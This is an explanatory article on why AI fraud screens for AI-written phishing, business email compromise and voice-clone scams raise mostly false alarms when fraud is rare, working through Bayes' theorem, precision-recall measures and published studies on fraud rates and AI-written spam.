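# Base rates and false alarms when AI screens for AI-generated fraud

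## What does an AI fraud screen do, and what has generative AI changed?

An AI fraud screen examines incoming emails or phone calls, estimates how likely each one is to be fraudulent, and triggers a response when that estimate is high enough. Email providers, employers, banks and phone companies run these screens, mostly out of sight of the people they protect. Criminals increasingly use AI too. They write messages with large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that read and write text, and imitate real people's voices with speech models. The fraudulent share of all traffic, called the base rate, is small, so even a screen that makes few mistakes can raise more false alarms than true ones.

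### From arrival to response

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department receives an email that appears to come from a regular supplier and asks her to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. Before the email reaches her inbox, the mail server checks the sender, mostly using three standards. Under SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, which lets the receiving server confirm which domain signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. DMARC ties both checks to the sender address that the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner request how mail that fails should be handled.

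These checks block many emails with forged addresses, but they establish only where an email came from. A fraudster can pass them by registering a domain one letter away from the supplier's and setting up all three standards correctly, or by stealing the password to the supplier's real account.

The server therefore also scores the email. A scoring model typically produces a single number, say between 0 and 1, from the age and reputation of the sending domain, the links and attachments, the history between sender and recipient, and the wording. A request to change bank details, for example, raises the score. The operator of the screen chooses a threshold, and the system raises an alarm when a score exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.8, the system flags an email that scores 0.83 and delivers one that scores 0.79.

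An alarm can lead to several responses, and many operators set a separate threshold for each. The screen may deliver a moderately suspicious email with a warning banner, but hold a highly suspicious one in quarantine outside the inbox or send it to a human analyst who decides whether to release it.

Suppose the fraudster follows up by phone, in a voice that sounds like the supplier's finance manager. In the United States, the carrier where the call starts can attach a signed statement that the caller has the right to use the displayed number. Call-screening software can compare the number's recent activity with that of known spam callers. A synthetic-voice detector, if the company or its bank runs one, scores short stretches of audio for traces of machine generation, and other software may transcribe the conversation and score the words. Much as with email, the system can then block the call,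 label it on the phone's display, warn the person who answered, or pass the caller to a trained employee for further identity checks. The main difference is that a server can hold an email for a minute while it runs more tests, whereas most of the evidence about a call arrives after the conversation has started.

### Types of fraud

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving up credentials, data or money. In mass phishing, also called generic phishing, the fraudster sends the same message to thousands of people, such as a notice that their password is about to expire. Because the message is repeated, a filter that has identified one copy can match the rest.

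Spear phishers tailor a message to its target, using details such as an employer, a hobby or a recent conference. Each message may be unique, so a filter has fewer copies to compare.

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which an email impersonates a colleague, manager or supplier, usually to redirect a payment. The clerk's invoice email is an example. BEC overlaps with spear phishing, but the email often contains no link or attachment, so a screen has to judge it by the sender, the wording and the context.

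In voice-clone fraud, criminals use synthetic speech to imitate a particular person. They pose as a relative who urgently needs money when targeting families, and as an executive when targeting companies. CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026) describes an FBI warning that criminals can use chatbots to write official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name and cloned voices to request the wire transfer.

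### Four outcomes and three rates

A screen can flag a fraudulent item or miss it, and it can pass a legitimate item or flag it. A flagged legitimate item is called a false alarm, or false positive. The table shows invented counts for a screen that examines 10,000 emails, 100 of them fraudulent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 (caught) | 10 (missed) | 100 |
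| Legitimate | 99 (false alarms) | 9,801 (correctly passed) | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Three rates summarize these counts:

- Recall is the share of fraudulent items that the screen flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items that the screen flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are fraudulent: 90 of 189, or about 48%.

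In this example, 52% of alarms are false even though the false-positive rate is only 1%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that the screen flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are actually fraud, so it also depends on how rare fraud is.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the operator lowers it, the same screen might catch 96 of the 100 fraudulent emails but flag 495 legitimate ones. Recall rises to 96%, the false-positive rate rises to 5%, and precision falls to about 16%. The screen catches six more fraudulent emails but raises 396 more false alarms. A detector's recall therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

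### Fluent text

People used to be able to spot many fraudulent messages by their bad writing. *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) notes that people easily recognized the less successful early attacks by their egregious spelling and grammatical errors and their crudely forged headers and subject lines. An LLM produces clean text on request, so a fraudster no longer needs to write well in the victim's language.

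The same study, from Brigham Young University, tested whether people could tell AI-written scam texts from human-written ones. The researchers gave 99 students and GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, the same instructions for writing personalized scam text messages. Twenty-five volunteers then each sorted 12 printed messages about themselves, six from each source, and marked the point above which they would have clicked the link. When asked which messages came from AI, they were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

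The volunteers said they would have clicked on 28% of the AI messages and 21.3% of the students' messages. With so few people, that gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.182). KSL's article on the study, *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, reported in September 2026 that AI had matched or beaten humans "in 80% of cases". The preprint gives 80.3% as the estimated probability that AI messages have any advantage, however small, and contains no count of cases. The experiment is much stronger evidence that wording no longer reveals the author than that AI is the more persuasive scammer.

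### Cheap tailoring

Spear phishing used to take a lot of work because somebody had to research each target and write to them individually. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, measured how much of that work LLMs have removed. As part of their motivation, they cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches.

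The team, led from TU Berlin, ran its experiment on 7,741 employees of a partner university as part of the university's regular phishing training. The team started with only email addresses, and a web search found public information about 4,010 of the employees. For most of these people, a chain of small, openly available LLMs running on the team's own hardware then used the search results to produce an email. One model extracted the relevant facts from the top five results, another turned them into a profile, and a third picked a plausible invented sender, such as a conference organizer. A fine-tuned version of the third model then wrote the email, which included a link.

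For comparison, a senior researcher wrote tailored emails to 100 randomly chosen employees. The researcher had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write each email. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, either a password-reset message based on real scams or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model.

The AI-tailored emails drew clicks from 10.0% of recipients, compared with 3.7% for generic emails written by AI and 4.1% for generic emails written by people. The researcher's tailored emails had the highest rate, at 24.2%, but this was based on 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, so the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 17% and 34%.

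AI tailoring probably raised the click rate by less than the near-tripling that Czybik and colleagues describe, because the groups they compared differed. Most recipients of the generic emails had no public information online, whereas every recipient of a tailored email did. The team also sent generic emails to some 600 people who did have public information, and their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the subgroup. Compared with those rates, the gain from tailoring looks closer to a doubling. Among recipients of tailored emails, people with the longest profiles clicked significantly less often than people with short or medium ones, perhaps because the models paraphrased long profiles into vaguer emails or because people with a large public presence are more wary.

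Other features of the design lowered the click rates. The university had told all employees that a phishing exercise was coming, and the team chose small local models over stronger commercial ones. An attacker with a current model and unsuspecting targets would probably get more clicks.

The cost matters more to the economics of fraud than the exact click rate does. Preparing 4,010 tailored emails took about 50 hours on one graphics processor of the kind available to rent and cost roughly $120, including $20 for web searches. That is less than $0.03 per email, or around $0.30 per click at the observed rate. The human author's emails were more than twice as persuasive, but each took seven minutes to write, or nearly 12 hours for all 100.

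The experiment also briefly tested automated screening. For the main trial, the university exempted the sender from its spam filter so that every email could arrive. When the team exposed its emails to the university's commercial filter, the filter flagged 1 of 3,949. This is a poor result, but it comes from one installation, and the emails linked to a harmless training page, so the filter had no malicious website or attachment to find. The team adds that the reused sender names would have exposed the campaign to a defender who knew to look for them.

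A smaller study by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found the same 54% click rate for fully automated emails and emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group. Its 101 participants were split into four groups of about 25, too few to rule out a substantial difference between AI and human experts in either direction. Click rates also depend heavily on who receives the emails and under what conditions, as the gap between 54% here and 10% in the university experiment illustrates. In both studies, automatically tailored emails still clearly outperformed the untailored emails they were compared with.

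### Cloned voices and automated conversation

Speech models have made a similar change to phone fraud. A fraudster can now copy a person's voice from a short recording, such as a clip on social media, and make the copy say anything. A familiar voice used to be reasonable evidence of who was calling, but it is now much weaker evidence. A clerk who checks a suspicious email by phoning the number in it may hear the voice she expects.

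AI can also continue the conversation after the first contact, which used to take up most of a scammer's working time. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) describes a simulated romance scam in which chatbots persuaded 46% of people to install a suspicious app, compared with 18% for human operators.

### Reported losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime in the United States, puts total reported losses for 2025 at $20.877 billion. The two largest categories were investment fraud, at $8.6 billion, and business email compromise (BEC), at $3 billion.

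The center's annual report for 2025 was the first to count AI-related fraud separately. It recorded 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That is about 4% of all reported losses. Most of the money, $632 million, went to investment scams. The FBI's breakdown, as reproduced by PIA West, lists only 1,764 AI-related complaints about BEC, with losses of $30.3 million, or about 1% of all BEC losses.

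These figures are a weak guide to how much fraud involves AI. The FBI identifies AI-related complaints from keywords and the complainants' own statements, according to a comment it gave The Register, quoted by Shadow AI Watch. It acknowledges that the true number could be higher. A clerk who has paid a false invoice usually cannot tell whether an LLM wrote the email. The keyword method could also overcount, for instance by including a scam that merely advertised an "AI trading" product.

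Many victims never file a complaint. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tries to correct for this and estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, more than seven times the reported total. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives the group's estimate for AI-enabled fraud as $6.3 billion. That is also about seven times the FBI's figure, so the adjustment appears to allow for victims who never filed a complaint but not for those who reported a fraud without realizing that it involved AI.

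## Why are most alarms false when fraud is rare?

When legitimate messages outnumber fraudulent ones by tens of thousands to one, wrongly flagging even a small fraction of the legitimate messages produces more false alarms than there are fraudulent messages to catch. In the earlier table, about half of the alarms were false when one email in 100 was fraudulent, and real fraud can be much rarer than that.

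### Counting the alarms

Suppose a company receives a million emails and one in 50,000 is fraudulent. This rate is plausible, because *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) reports that business email compromise made up less than one in 50,000 emails in its corporate dataset. The company then has 20 fraudulent emails and 999,980 legitimate ones.

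The screen has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On average, it flags 19.8 of the 20 fraudulent emails and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.2%, or one fraudulent email in every 506 alarms.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's error rates while ignoring how rare the fraud is. Many people would make this mistake and expect an alarm from this screen to be right 99% of the time.

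The screen is still useful. Before screening, each email had a one in 50,000 chance of being fraudulent. After screening, the chance is about one in 506 for a flagged email and about one in 5 million for an email that passes. The analyst can find nearly all the fraud by reading the 1% of emails that are flagged, though most of those emails will be legitimate.

### Bayes' theorem

The same calculation works for any detector. Bayes' theorem turns the probability of an alarm given fraud into the probability of fraud given an alarm:

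P(fraud | alarm) = P(alarm | fraud) × P(fraud) ÷ P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is precision. On the right, P(alarm | fraud) is recall and P(fraud) is the base rate. P(alarm) is the share of all items that the detector flags, which is the sum of the fraud it catches and the legitimate items it flags by mistake. Writing out that sum gives:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

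For the million emails, the numerator is 0.99 × 0.00002, or 0.0000198. The false-alarm term is 0.01 × 0.99998, or about 0.01, which is 505 times the numerator. Dividing the numerator by the sum of the two gives a precision of 0.00198, the same 0.2% as before.

Bayes' theorem is easier to use with odds, which compare fraudulent items with legitimate ones instead of with the total:

odds of fraud after an alarm = odds of fraud before the alarm × likelihood ratio

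The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal appears in fraudulent items than in legitimate ones. For an alarm, it is recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 99% ÷ 1% = 99. The odds of fraud before the alarm, called the prior odds, are 1 to 49,999. Multiplying them by 99 gives the odds after the alarm, which are 99 to 49,999, or about 1 to 505.

In this form, the likelihood ratio describes the detector and the prior odds describe the mail it screens. If half of the emails were fraudulent, the prior odds would be 1 to 1, and the same alarm would be right 99% of the time. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, do the calculation for a weaker detector with a likelihood ratio of 8. Its precision falls from 0.889 to 0.008 as the base rate falls from 50% to 0.1%, with no change in the detector.

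Odds also make it easy to combine evidence. If a second signal has a likelihood ratio of 99 and its errors are independent of the first, an email that triggers both has a 16% chance of being fraudulent. A third such signal raises the chance to 95%. But independence is hard to achieve, because two models that read the same text will often make the same mistake, such as flagging a real supplier who has changed banks.

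### How low the false-positive rate must be

The formula can also be solved for the false-positive rate that a given precision requires:

false-positive rate = recall × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision)

For half of its alarms to be right, the screen can raise only as many false alarms as true ones. That is about 20 among nearly a million legitimate emails, a false-positive rate of about one in 50,000. For 95% of its alarms to be right, it can raise only one false alarm for every 19 true ones, a rate of about one in a million. The screen in the example has a rate of one in 100, so it would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of about 500 to reach 50% precision and nearly 10,000 to reach 95%.

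Better recall barely reduces the share of alarms that are false. Raising recall from 99% to 100% adds 0.2 true alarms per million emails and leaves precision at 0.2%. Cutting the false-positive rate by 90% raises precision to 1.9%. An operator who wants fewer false alarms will therefore usually raise the threshold and accept some missed fraud.

Both ends of this range appear in practice. Cidon and colleagues designed their detector for one false positive in a million emails and 95% precision. They contrast this goal with an earlier system in which only one alert in 500 was a real attack.

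### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem well before AI-written fraud appeared. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied Bayes' theorem to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. An expanded version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the result with published tests of real detectors.

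Axelsson illustrated the base-rate fallacy with a medical test. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

He then imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers wrote a million log entries a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about 10 entries. Grouping the entries into events of 10 gave 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. The base rate was therefore one in 50,000, which happens to match the email example.

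With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, precision at this site would be 66%. Lowering recall to a more realistic 70% reduces precision only to 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, because the site's security officer would then receive 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognize attacks.

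How low the false-positive rate must be depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson set the limit at 50% of alarms being false, and thought that most operators would have lost faith in the system by that point. He relied on research on power stations, paper mills and ships, and acknowledged that nobody had run comparable experiments on intrusion detection. The limit is therefore a judgment about human behavior and is less certain than the arithmetic.

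He became less doubtful about the technology between the two versions. In 1999 he doubted that any type of detector could combine a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 with a recall of 50% to 70%. By 2000 he had test results in which detectors that flagged unusual behavior produced at least ten times too many false alarms, but some that looked for known attack patterns came close to the target. Some of those tests used simulated traffic, so he left open whether the detectors would do as well in real use.

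Most of Axelsson's assumptions carry over to email. Fraud is rare there too, and an email is a more natural unit to count than the groups of 10 log entries he had to choose somewhat arbitrarily. His assumption of a single security officer fits less well, because a mail server responds to many alarms automatically and much of the harm from a false alarm falls on recipients. Axelsson also treated all intrusions as one class, while email fraud includes several types with different base rates, so the same screen can have good precision for mass phishing and poor precision for BEC.

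Axelsson expected the base rate to stay low because computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in attacks. AI could increase the base rate for email by making fraudulent messages cheaper to tailor, but most alarms would still be false after a moderate increase. If fraud became ten times as common, the screen in the example would raise 198 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones per million emails, a precision of 1.9%.

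Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argued that the fallacy persisted and that researchers still had no clear idea what counts as a low false-positive rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the fallacy fully present in 10% of them. But when Arp and colleagues surveyed people who had written the papers, 77% of the 49 who replied agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in security research.

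### Phishing websites at lower base rates

*PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the software company OpenText, measured the effect on real data. It examined the websites that phishing messages link to, rather than the messages. The dataset has about 617,000 web pages, including 250,000 phishing pages reported to security organizations. The legitimate pages came mostly from the anonymized browsing records of more than six million users of a security product.

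The team trained detectors on older pages and tested them on newer ones, after removing test pages that closely resembled any page in the training data. They made the test harder by adding legitimate pages from about 170 brands that phishers often imitate, dropping near-duplicates, and discarding some of the easiest phishing pages to recognize. Phishing pages made up 24% of the resulting benchmark.

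The team created five lower base rates, from 5% to 0.05%, by keeping the legitimate pages and drawing random samples of the phishing pages. A test set with a low base rate contains very few phishing pages, so one unusual sample can distort the result. The team therefore drew more samples at the lower rates, from 5 test sets at 5% to 586 at 0.05%, for a total of 975.

They compared four detectors, each of which read a page's web address and its underlying code:

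- a linear model, which adds up weighted features such as short character sequences and the length of the address
- a small neural network that uses the same kinds of features
- GTE, a pretrained language model that the team trained further on the phishing data
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose LLM from Google, which received instructions but no training examples

The table shows each detector's precision at the threshold where it catches 90% of phishing pages. The last column is calculated from GTE's precision using the formula above.

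| Base rate | Linear model | Small neural network | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GTE | GTE's implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.74% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.79% |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.77% |
| 0.5% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.76% |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.49% |
| 0.05% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.46% |

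GTE was the best detector at every base rate. As the base rate fell, its precision dropped from 0.97 to 0.09, so about ten of every eleven alarms were false at the lowest base rate. Its false-positive rate stayed between about 0.5% and 0.8%, and it appears to have made slightly fewer mistakes at the lowest base rates.

That small improvement is probably a side effect of the averaging. Each test set has only a few phishing pages, so the threshold that catches 90% of them varies a lot, and a few sets that have very high precision by chance pull up the average. With GTE's false-positive rate held at 0.74%, the formula gives a precision of about 0.06 at the lowest base rate instead of 0.09.

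High base rates also hide differences between detectors. GTE's precision is only slightly higher than the linear model's at a base rate of 24% (0.97 against 0.90), but six times the linear model's at 0.05%. A buyer who saw only the first comparison might choose the linear model and receive several times as many false alarms.

Dalton and colleagues attribute much of the strong performance reported in earlier research to unrealistic test sets. Several well-known phishing detectors had been tested on sets in which half of the pages were phishing. Even the lowest base rate in PhreshPhish is one in 2,000. If phishing were 25 times rarer, at one page in 50,000, only about 0.2% of the pages flagged by a detector with GTE's recall and a false-positive rate of 0.74% would be phishing.

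The experiment changed the number of phishing pages but kept the same legitimate pages, so the false-positive rate was unlikely to change much. The results show how much the base rate alone can reduce precision, but not whether a detector would keep the same false-positive rate on another organization's traffic, where the legitimate pages may look quite different.

### Accuracy, ROC curves and precision-recall curves

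Some common performance measures don't reflect this problem. One is accuracy, the share of all items that a detector classifies correctly. The screen in the million-email example is 99% accurate, but a screen that never raised an alarm would be 99.998% accurate and miss all 20 fraudulent emails.

Researchers often use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead. It plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fraudulent item above a randomly chosen legitimate one. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

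An ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. Each of these rates is calculated within a single class, so the curve does not change when the mix of fraudulent and legitimate items changes. A precision-recall curve does change with the mix, because precision depends on both classes.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with two test groups, one with a base rate of 50% and one with 5%. Their ROC curves are identical, with an area under the curve of 0.934. Average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve, is 0.918 in the 50% group and 0.463 in the 5% group.

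*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows the same effect in counts. In its simulation, one point on an ROC curve represents 500 true alarms and 160 false ones when the two classes are the same size. With ten times as many legitimate items, the same point represents 500 true alarms and 1,600 false ones, so precision drops from about 76% to 24%.

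ROC curves also show the useful thresholds at too small a scale to see. At a base rate of one in 50,000, a useful screen needs a false-positive rate of around one in 50,000 or less. On a chart 10 centimeters wide, that range takes up two thousandths of a millimeter. Nearly all the area under the curve comes from thresholds that no operator would choose. In PhreshPhish, most detectors had ROC areas close to 1 on the full benchmark, including some whose precision later fell to 0.02 or less.

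Whether the area under the precision-recall curve is a better score than the area under the ROC curve depends on the purpose. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that the two areas weight mistakes differently. When a model corrects the order of a legitimate item ranked directly above a fraudulent one, the ROC area rises by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but the precision-recall area rises more if the pair is near the top. The precision-recall area therefore suits a team that can investigate only the highest scores. It suits a bank less well if one missed fraud would cost far more than many false alarms, because the frauds it most needs to find may have low scores.

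McDermott and colleagues also show that choosing models by the area under the precision-recall curve can favor groups in which positive cases are more common. An email screen chosen this way could protect a heavily targeted finance department better but improve little for everyone else.

An operator needs to know how many alarms will be false at a particular threshold and base rate. The area under a curve is a poor guide to this, whichever curve is used. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends measuring recall and the false-positive rate on a test set large enough to estimate both well, then calculating precision for each base rate of interest. The test set does not need a realistic base rate, as long as whoever reports the results does this calculation.

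### When low precision is acceptable

A low-precision alarm can still be worth checking if the check is cheap and a missed fraud is expensive. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, criticize fixed false-alarm targets, including Axelsson's, for leaving out these costs. Their cost ratio is the cost of failing to respond to a real intrusion divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm.

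In this model, responding to an alarm is worthwhile when the cost ratio multiplied by the odds that the alarm is true exceeds 1. At a ratio of 500, precision must exceed one in 501, or about 0.2%. Precision in the million-email example is one in 506, just below that threshold.

Ulvila and Gaffney also worked out the best setting for a detector on simulated traffic with 43 intrusions in 660,000 network sessions. At the same cost ratio of 500, the cheapest setting had a recall of 72% and a false-positive rate of 15 in 100,000. By Bayes' theorem, precision at that setting is about 24%, so about three of every four alarms would be false. That is well beyond the limit Axelsson assumed, but responding to the alarms would still cost less than ignoring them.

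The same reasoning applies to email. If checking an alarm cost $1, the company in the example would spend about $506 for each fraudulent email it found. That would be worth spending to stop a false invoice for $50,000, but not a scam that usually fails. The $506 figure assumes that analysts check the last of the 10,020 alarms as carefully as the first, which is doubtful when 99.8% of them are false.

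## How rare is AI-generated fraud, and how can a detector's errors be measured?

Published rates of email fraud range from about one message in 50,000 to one in tens of millions, depending on what the researchers counted and which mail they examined. To estimate how much mail is AI-generated fraud, researchers first estimate how much is fraudulent, and then how much of that fraud an AI model wrote. Both steps rely on detectors that make mistakes.

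### Counts from real mailboxes

The rate of one in 50,000 in the previous section came from customers of Barracuda Networks. Cidon and colleagues searched 200 million emails that the company's system processed in June 2018 and found 4,221 BEC emails, or about one in 47,000.

*Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,902 lateral phishing emails among 113 million emails sent from employee accounts at 92 organizations between April and October 2018. In lateral phishing, criminals hijack an employee's account and send phishing emails from it.

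*Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) studied a single employer, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, over nearly four years. The lab's logs covered 373 million emails, and its incident database listed only seven successful spear-phishing attacks, one of them an exercise by an outside security firm. Security staff then reviewed 15,521 alerts from early versions of the team's detector, which brought the total to 19 campaigns.

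| Study | What the researchers counted | Number found | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cidon and colleagues | BEC emails | 4,221 | 1 in 47,000 emails |
| Ho and colleagues, 92 organizations | Lateral phishing emails | 1,902 | 1 in 59,000 emails |
| Ho and colleagues, 92 organizations | Lateral phishing incidents | 180 | 1 in 630,000 emails |
| Ho and colleagues, Berkeley | Successful attacks already on record | 7 | 1 in 53 million emails |
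| Ho and colleagues, Berkeley | Campaigns known after the staff review | 19 | 1 in 20 million emails |

Much of the spread comes from definitions. The BEC count covers only emails in which an outsider poses as a named employee. It would leave out the fake supplier who wrote to the accounts clerk and a message signed "HR team". The Berkeley count is of spear-phishing campaigns, each of which may include many emails, and it covers only those in which somebody clicked the link.

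The measured rate also depends on which organizations are sampled. For the lateral phishing study, the researchers picked 23 of the 92 organizations because they had already reported such attacks, and drew the other 69 at random. Only 10 of those 69 were affected. If the affected organizations in the two groups were otherwise alike, the rate in a purely random sample would be closer to one in 150,000 than one in 59,000.

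### Where and when the counting happens

The base rate also changes along the screening process. Cidon and colleagues counted emails that had already passed a spam filter, so their rate applies to mail reaching a second product. Their detector has two stages. BEC makes up one in 47,000 of the emails entering the first stage, but 11.7%, or about one in nine, of the emails that stage flags for the second. A base rate is of little use to an operator unless it was measured at the point where the operator's screen will run.

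Attacks also come in bursts, which an average rate doesn't show. The 1,902 lateral phishing emails came from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organizations, and the researchers found none at the other 59. At the average rate, a company whose staff send 10,000 emails a day would send one lateral phishing email every six days. More typically, it would send none for two months and then about ten in one incident, so on most days every alarm would be false.

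Bursts also reduce the evidence in a dataset. Emails from one incident resemble one another, so a detector that catches one will probably catch the rest. The lateral phishing team therefore scored its detector on the 180 incidents, each defined as one subject line from one account, instead of the 1,902 emails.

Tallies of reported attacks are even harder to turn into a base rate, because they don't include a count of legitimate mail and they depend on how reports are collected. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025*, from APWG, an industry group that gathers phishing reports, gives 3.8 million phishing attacks for 2025. It also shows recorded spam campaigns falling by 45% in one quarter, from 81,710 to 45,355. Mail systems had begun to block users from forwarding phishing emails to the group, so the fall may be a poor measure of changes in criminal activity. APWG's *Phishing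 Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* still warns of this reporting problem.

### How much of the fraud does AI write?

Nobody can tell for certain whether an LLM wrote a particular email. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) therefore measured AI-text detectors' false-positive rates on real malicious emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, assumed that people had written practically all of these emails, so they could count every flag as a false positive without judging the messages one by one. To check how well the detectors recognized AI text, they generated a varied set of emails with LLMs.

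They then ran three detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. All three showed a steady rise in AI use after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise detector, they estimated that LLMs wrote at least 51% of spam and 14% of BEC emails in April 2025.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* reports that the AI-generated emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the rest, but were no more urgent in tone. Some were reworded copies of one message, which suggests that attackers were testing which version worked best. In Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, lead author Wei Hao concludes that attackers mainly use AI to improve their writing and have kept their old strategies.

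The method assumes that the false-positive rate has stayed the same since 2022, although people may have started to write more like chatbots. It also uses the researchers' own AI emails to stand in for those of criminals, who may use different models and instructions. The sample contains only email that Barracuda caught, so if AI-written fraud gets past filters more often than other fraud, its true share is higher than the estimate.

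If 14% of BEC emails are AI-written and one email in 50,000 is BEC, then about one email in 360,000 is an AI-written BEC email. This estimate is rough because the two numbers come from different years and may rest on different definitions of BEC.

Some companies report far higher rates of AI use. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on LLM-written phishing, repeats a claim by the security-training company KnowBe4 that 82% of phishing emails involve LLMs. According to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*, the software company Kaseya cites industry research that puts the share at 83% for phishing and 40% for business email compromise (BEC). The same article gives click rates of 54% for AI-generated phishing and 12% for standard phishing. These match the rates in the small experiment by Heiding and colleagues, so they probably don't describe criminals' emails.

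Hoxhunt, which trains employees to report phishing, found much less AI-generated phishing for most of 2025. In the company's *Phishing Trends Report*, Baker and Cartier (2026) put the share below 5% in each of the first 11 months. It rose from 4% in November to 56% in December, then fell to 40% in January 2026.

Different definitions explain part of the gap. Kaseya's figure covers emails that use AI content "in some way", which could include a message that a person wrote and an LLM translated. Hao and colleagues counted emails that a calibrated detector classified as LLM-written. Hoxhunt's analysts looked for surface clues in the email or the web page it linked to, such as emojis, rounded buttons, polished grammar and hidden labels like "Main Content" in the code. A plain-text email from an LLM would show few of these clues, and a tidy template by a human designer might show several.

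The samples differ as well. Hoxhunt's sample includes only phishing that got past a filter and that an employee noticed and reported. If filters stop most AI-written spam, AI could write half of all spam and still account for little of what reaches Hoxhunt. The December jump is harder to interpret. Baker and Cartier describe mass campaigns built on similar templates, so a few large senders switching to AI could have raised the share a lot. The November sample was also smaller than the later ones.

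Each of these percentages is a share of malicious mail, so none is a base rate in the sense used here. If the AI share of BEC rose from 14% to 100% while the amount of BEC stayed the same, the base rate for a BEC screen would still be one in 50,000.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

If a detector flags 43% of a batch of spam as AI-written, the true share could be higher or lower, because some of the flags are false and some AI-written emails escape. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for use in disease screening. It starts from the two sources of flags:

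flagged share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose the detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% (invented numbers, not those of Hao and colleagues). With 43% of the spam flagged, the estimated share written by AI is (0.43 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or about 51%. If the false-positive rate were really 6%, the estimate would fall only to 50%. An error in recall would matter more. If recall were really 60%, the estimate would rise to 69%.

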